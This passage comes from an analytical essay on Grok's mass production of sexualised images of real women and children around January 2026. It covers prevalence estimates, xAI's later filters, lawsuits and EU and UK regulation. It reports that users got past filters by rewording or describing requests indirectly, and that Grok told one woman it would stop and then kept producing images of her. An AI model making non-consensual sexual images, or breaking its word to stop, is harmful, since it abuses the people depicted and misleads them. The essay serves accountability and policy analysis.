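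Few people were in a position to object. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, and struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

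xAI therefore had very little safety effort to shift to serious harms, as premise 4 requires, and permission created new work for it. After the scandal of January 2026, the company advertised for safety staff whose duties included detecting abuse and protecting children.

Users were asking Grok for sexual images of real people before xAI officially offered sexual images of invented ones, which matters for judging whether permission caused that scandal. A worker on Grok's image generator recalled that from spring 2025, before the companions and the "spicy" setting existed, requests to "undress" someone were common, and guessed that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. However, xAI had started relaxing its internal rules at about the same time.

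### The images of December and January

In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image editing into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the nine days after it, Grok posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Many users were asking it to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children.

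The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to a total of about 4.6 million images gives about three million sexualised images. SpaceDaily quotes the CCDH as saying that these included "23,000 that appear to depict children".

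The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages add further uncertainty.

Other writers have overstated the estimate. The CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* calls all three million images "explicit", although many may have shown only someone in a bikini. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but that figure was an estimate rather than a minimum, and it was based on how the images looked, not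 on a legal judgement.

The CCDH also did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million images could therefore include invented adults and users' pictures of themselves. Nobody knows how many of them an adult setting with sensible rules would have allowed.

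Two other groups made independent counts. The New York Times used two AI models to analyze Grok's images and checked some of the results by hand. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, looked for people wearing very little.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | About half showed people in minimal attire |
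| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised (men, women or children) |
| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women |

Fortune (2026) reported another researcher's higher estimate of 85 per cent. The estimates differ because they use different definitions, but under each definition sexualised images made up a very large part of what Grok produced.

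Almost none of this required a jailbreak. AI Forensics found that "users did not need to circumvent the system", because Grok responded to simple requests. Musk, by contrast, said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected. AI Forensics' account fits the numbers far better, since a few hackers were unlikely to produce millions of images.

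In early January, people were getting always-prohibited content by asking for it, so a provider that judged its safeguards by the number of jailbreaks would have missed the problem.

Many of these users had probably never made such a picture before using Grok. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and images aren't equivalent, but Grok produced far more than the forum hosted. Public replies on X showed users which requests worked and what they produced, and the site's owner was treating bikini pictures as a joke. The habit probably spread so fast because people imitated what they saw, but the editing tool was also new and free, and nobody has separated its effect from that of imitation.

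### What users did when xAI added limits

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. In AI Forensics' data, verified accounts made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent.

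Charging for images should reduce their number but wouldn't obviously change what they show. So xAI's filters had probably begun to work before the announcement, unless the craze was fading on its own.

Many users kept trying despite the restrictions. As early as 6 January, *Follow-Up* (2026) by Copyleaks, which sells detection tools, described people rewording requests after X had blocked some prompts. After the mid-January limits, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

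People could also go to Grok's own website or app, where the new limits didn't apply. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That doesn't show how many of the users had come from X.

Journalists kept testing through the spring:

- In February, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts and found that Grok still produced sexualised images without consent, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).
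- In April, NBC News found dozens of such images that users had posted on X in the previous month. NewsX reports that people had found ways round the new safeguards.
- In June, WIRED went through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a member of Congress. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly.

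The January figures, in the millions, can't be compared directly with the later ones, in the dozens. The first are estimates of everything Grok posted on X, while the later ones count only what a few reporters found, and Grok's website keeps users' creations private by default. Still, researchers told WIRED that the filters appeared to have reduced "undress" images, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters.

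Nearly all of these people wanted images of real women, which no adult mode would permit, so their persistence is not evidence that people who want lawful erotica would keep jailbreaking if it were allowed. Some had been jailbreaking for years. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* points to 404 Media's reporting on a group whose members look for ways past the limits of various AI image generators. By early 2026 the reporter had been following the group for a couple of years, so it began well before Grok had a "spicy" setting.

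WIRED also found fully explicit Grok videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. International Business Times UK reports that users often got graphic results past the filters by describing things indirectly. Musk's rule already allowed some nudity of imaginary adults, but these users still worked around the filters to get more explicit content.

This is the clearest example of users testing a new limit after a provider relaxed the old one. The milder images may have made people want more explicit ones, as some OpenAI staff feared would happen with adult mode. In that case permission created new attempts, the *N* in the formula. Or these users may have wanted explicit videos all along, which xAI's rule didn't allow. Permission then created no new demand but left the existing demand unmet, which makes *p* low. Only a record of the same people's earlier requests could distinguish between these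 explanations.

xAI accidentally ran a small experiment at the end of April 2026. Its filters suddenly began to block image edits, harmless ones included, and subscribers who had paid $30 for three months complained on Reddit. By 1 May, users were reporting that sexual edits worked again in Grok Imagine, though filters still blocked some attempts in chat, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If permission holds jailbreaking down, attempts should have jumped while the block lasted and dropped when it lifted. xAI could check this in its logs, but the public evidence consists of complaints.

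An outside researcher could partly answer this question without xAI's help, because requests to Grok's account on X are public posts. The researcher could track the accounts that asked for forbidden edits in early January and see which stopped after the limits took effect, which reworded their requests, and which switched to invented people. No one seems to have done this. Such a study would also miss private text conversations, which are closest to what OpenAI had planned.

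### The legal position in December 2026

Regulators have been investigating for almost a year, and the two main European cases have not reached a decision.

Ofcom, Britain's regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. In October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It had also found that accounts not verified as adult could in some circumstances reach pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this flaw, which was not directly connected with Grok. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The investigation covers X but not xAI because of how the Online Safety Act is written, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*.

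The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The investigation was still unresolved on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a "low risk item".

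French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026). Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had broken the law by launching its image tool without appropriate safeguards, and that the company had not yet shown that the safeguards it added later worked.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January over sexual images of her, and xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service (Futurism has a timeline). She told PBS that Grok's replies had acknowledged her lack of consent and said it would stop, but that it then kept making more explicit pictures. A class action followed in California in March, and in November *Klagen gegen xAI* (Dobler, 2026) described lawsuits alleging that Grok had made sexualised images from photographs of children. SpaceX told prospective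 investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Companies may not sell AI systems designed to produce such images or child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell general systems that lack reasonable safety measures against producing either (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026).

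The ban does not cover sexual images of fictional adults, so a provider can still permit adult content in Europe. But if its model can also undress real people in images, the provider now has to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent this.

### Was permission the problem?

Supporters of an adult mode can fairly reply that xAI never tried one with strong safeguards. A company can permit erotica without letting strangers alter a woman's photograph and publish the result under her post. OpenAI's text-only plan would have excluded photographs, and its users would have written in private, with no audience to impress and no other users' examples to copy. OpenAI also planned a stronger age check and had far more safety staff than xAI. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service.

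This defence is mostly right about what caused the January scandal. The scandal required an editing tool with weak filters, but it could have happened without "spicy" mode or Ani. Requests to undress people had begun before either existed.

The defence is weaker as a prediction of what other companies would do. The Washington Post reported that xAI embraced sexual material to attract more users. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, although the publicity would have helped. A company that permits sexual content to grow has a reason to keep its safeguards light, because strict ones annoy the customers it has just attracted, as the complaints in April showed. Lawsuits and the new European fines give companies a reason to strengthen safeguards, but xAI tightened its rules only after the damage was public.

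After January, xAI came closer than anyone else has to testing permission with better safeguards. It continued to allow sexual images of imaginary adults but added filters against undressing real ones, and the number of undressing images apparently fell. This is modest evidence that a provider can permit adult content and still suppress some always-prohibited content. But when WIRED tried the kind of prompts behind the June images on other chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused them all, while Google's Gemini refused one and carried out another. Grok's safeguards were still weaker than those of companies that had kept stricter rules.

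The xAI case provides almost no evidence about whether permitting sexual text reduces jailbreaking. The counts, the retests and most of the legal action concern pictures. xAI has allowed sexual text conversations since July 2025 with almost no age check. It could use its logs to check whether fewer people now paste in jailbreaks to get them, but it hasn't published that comparison.
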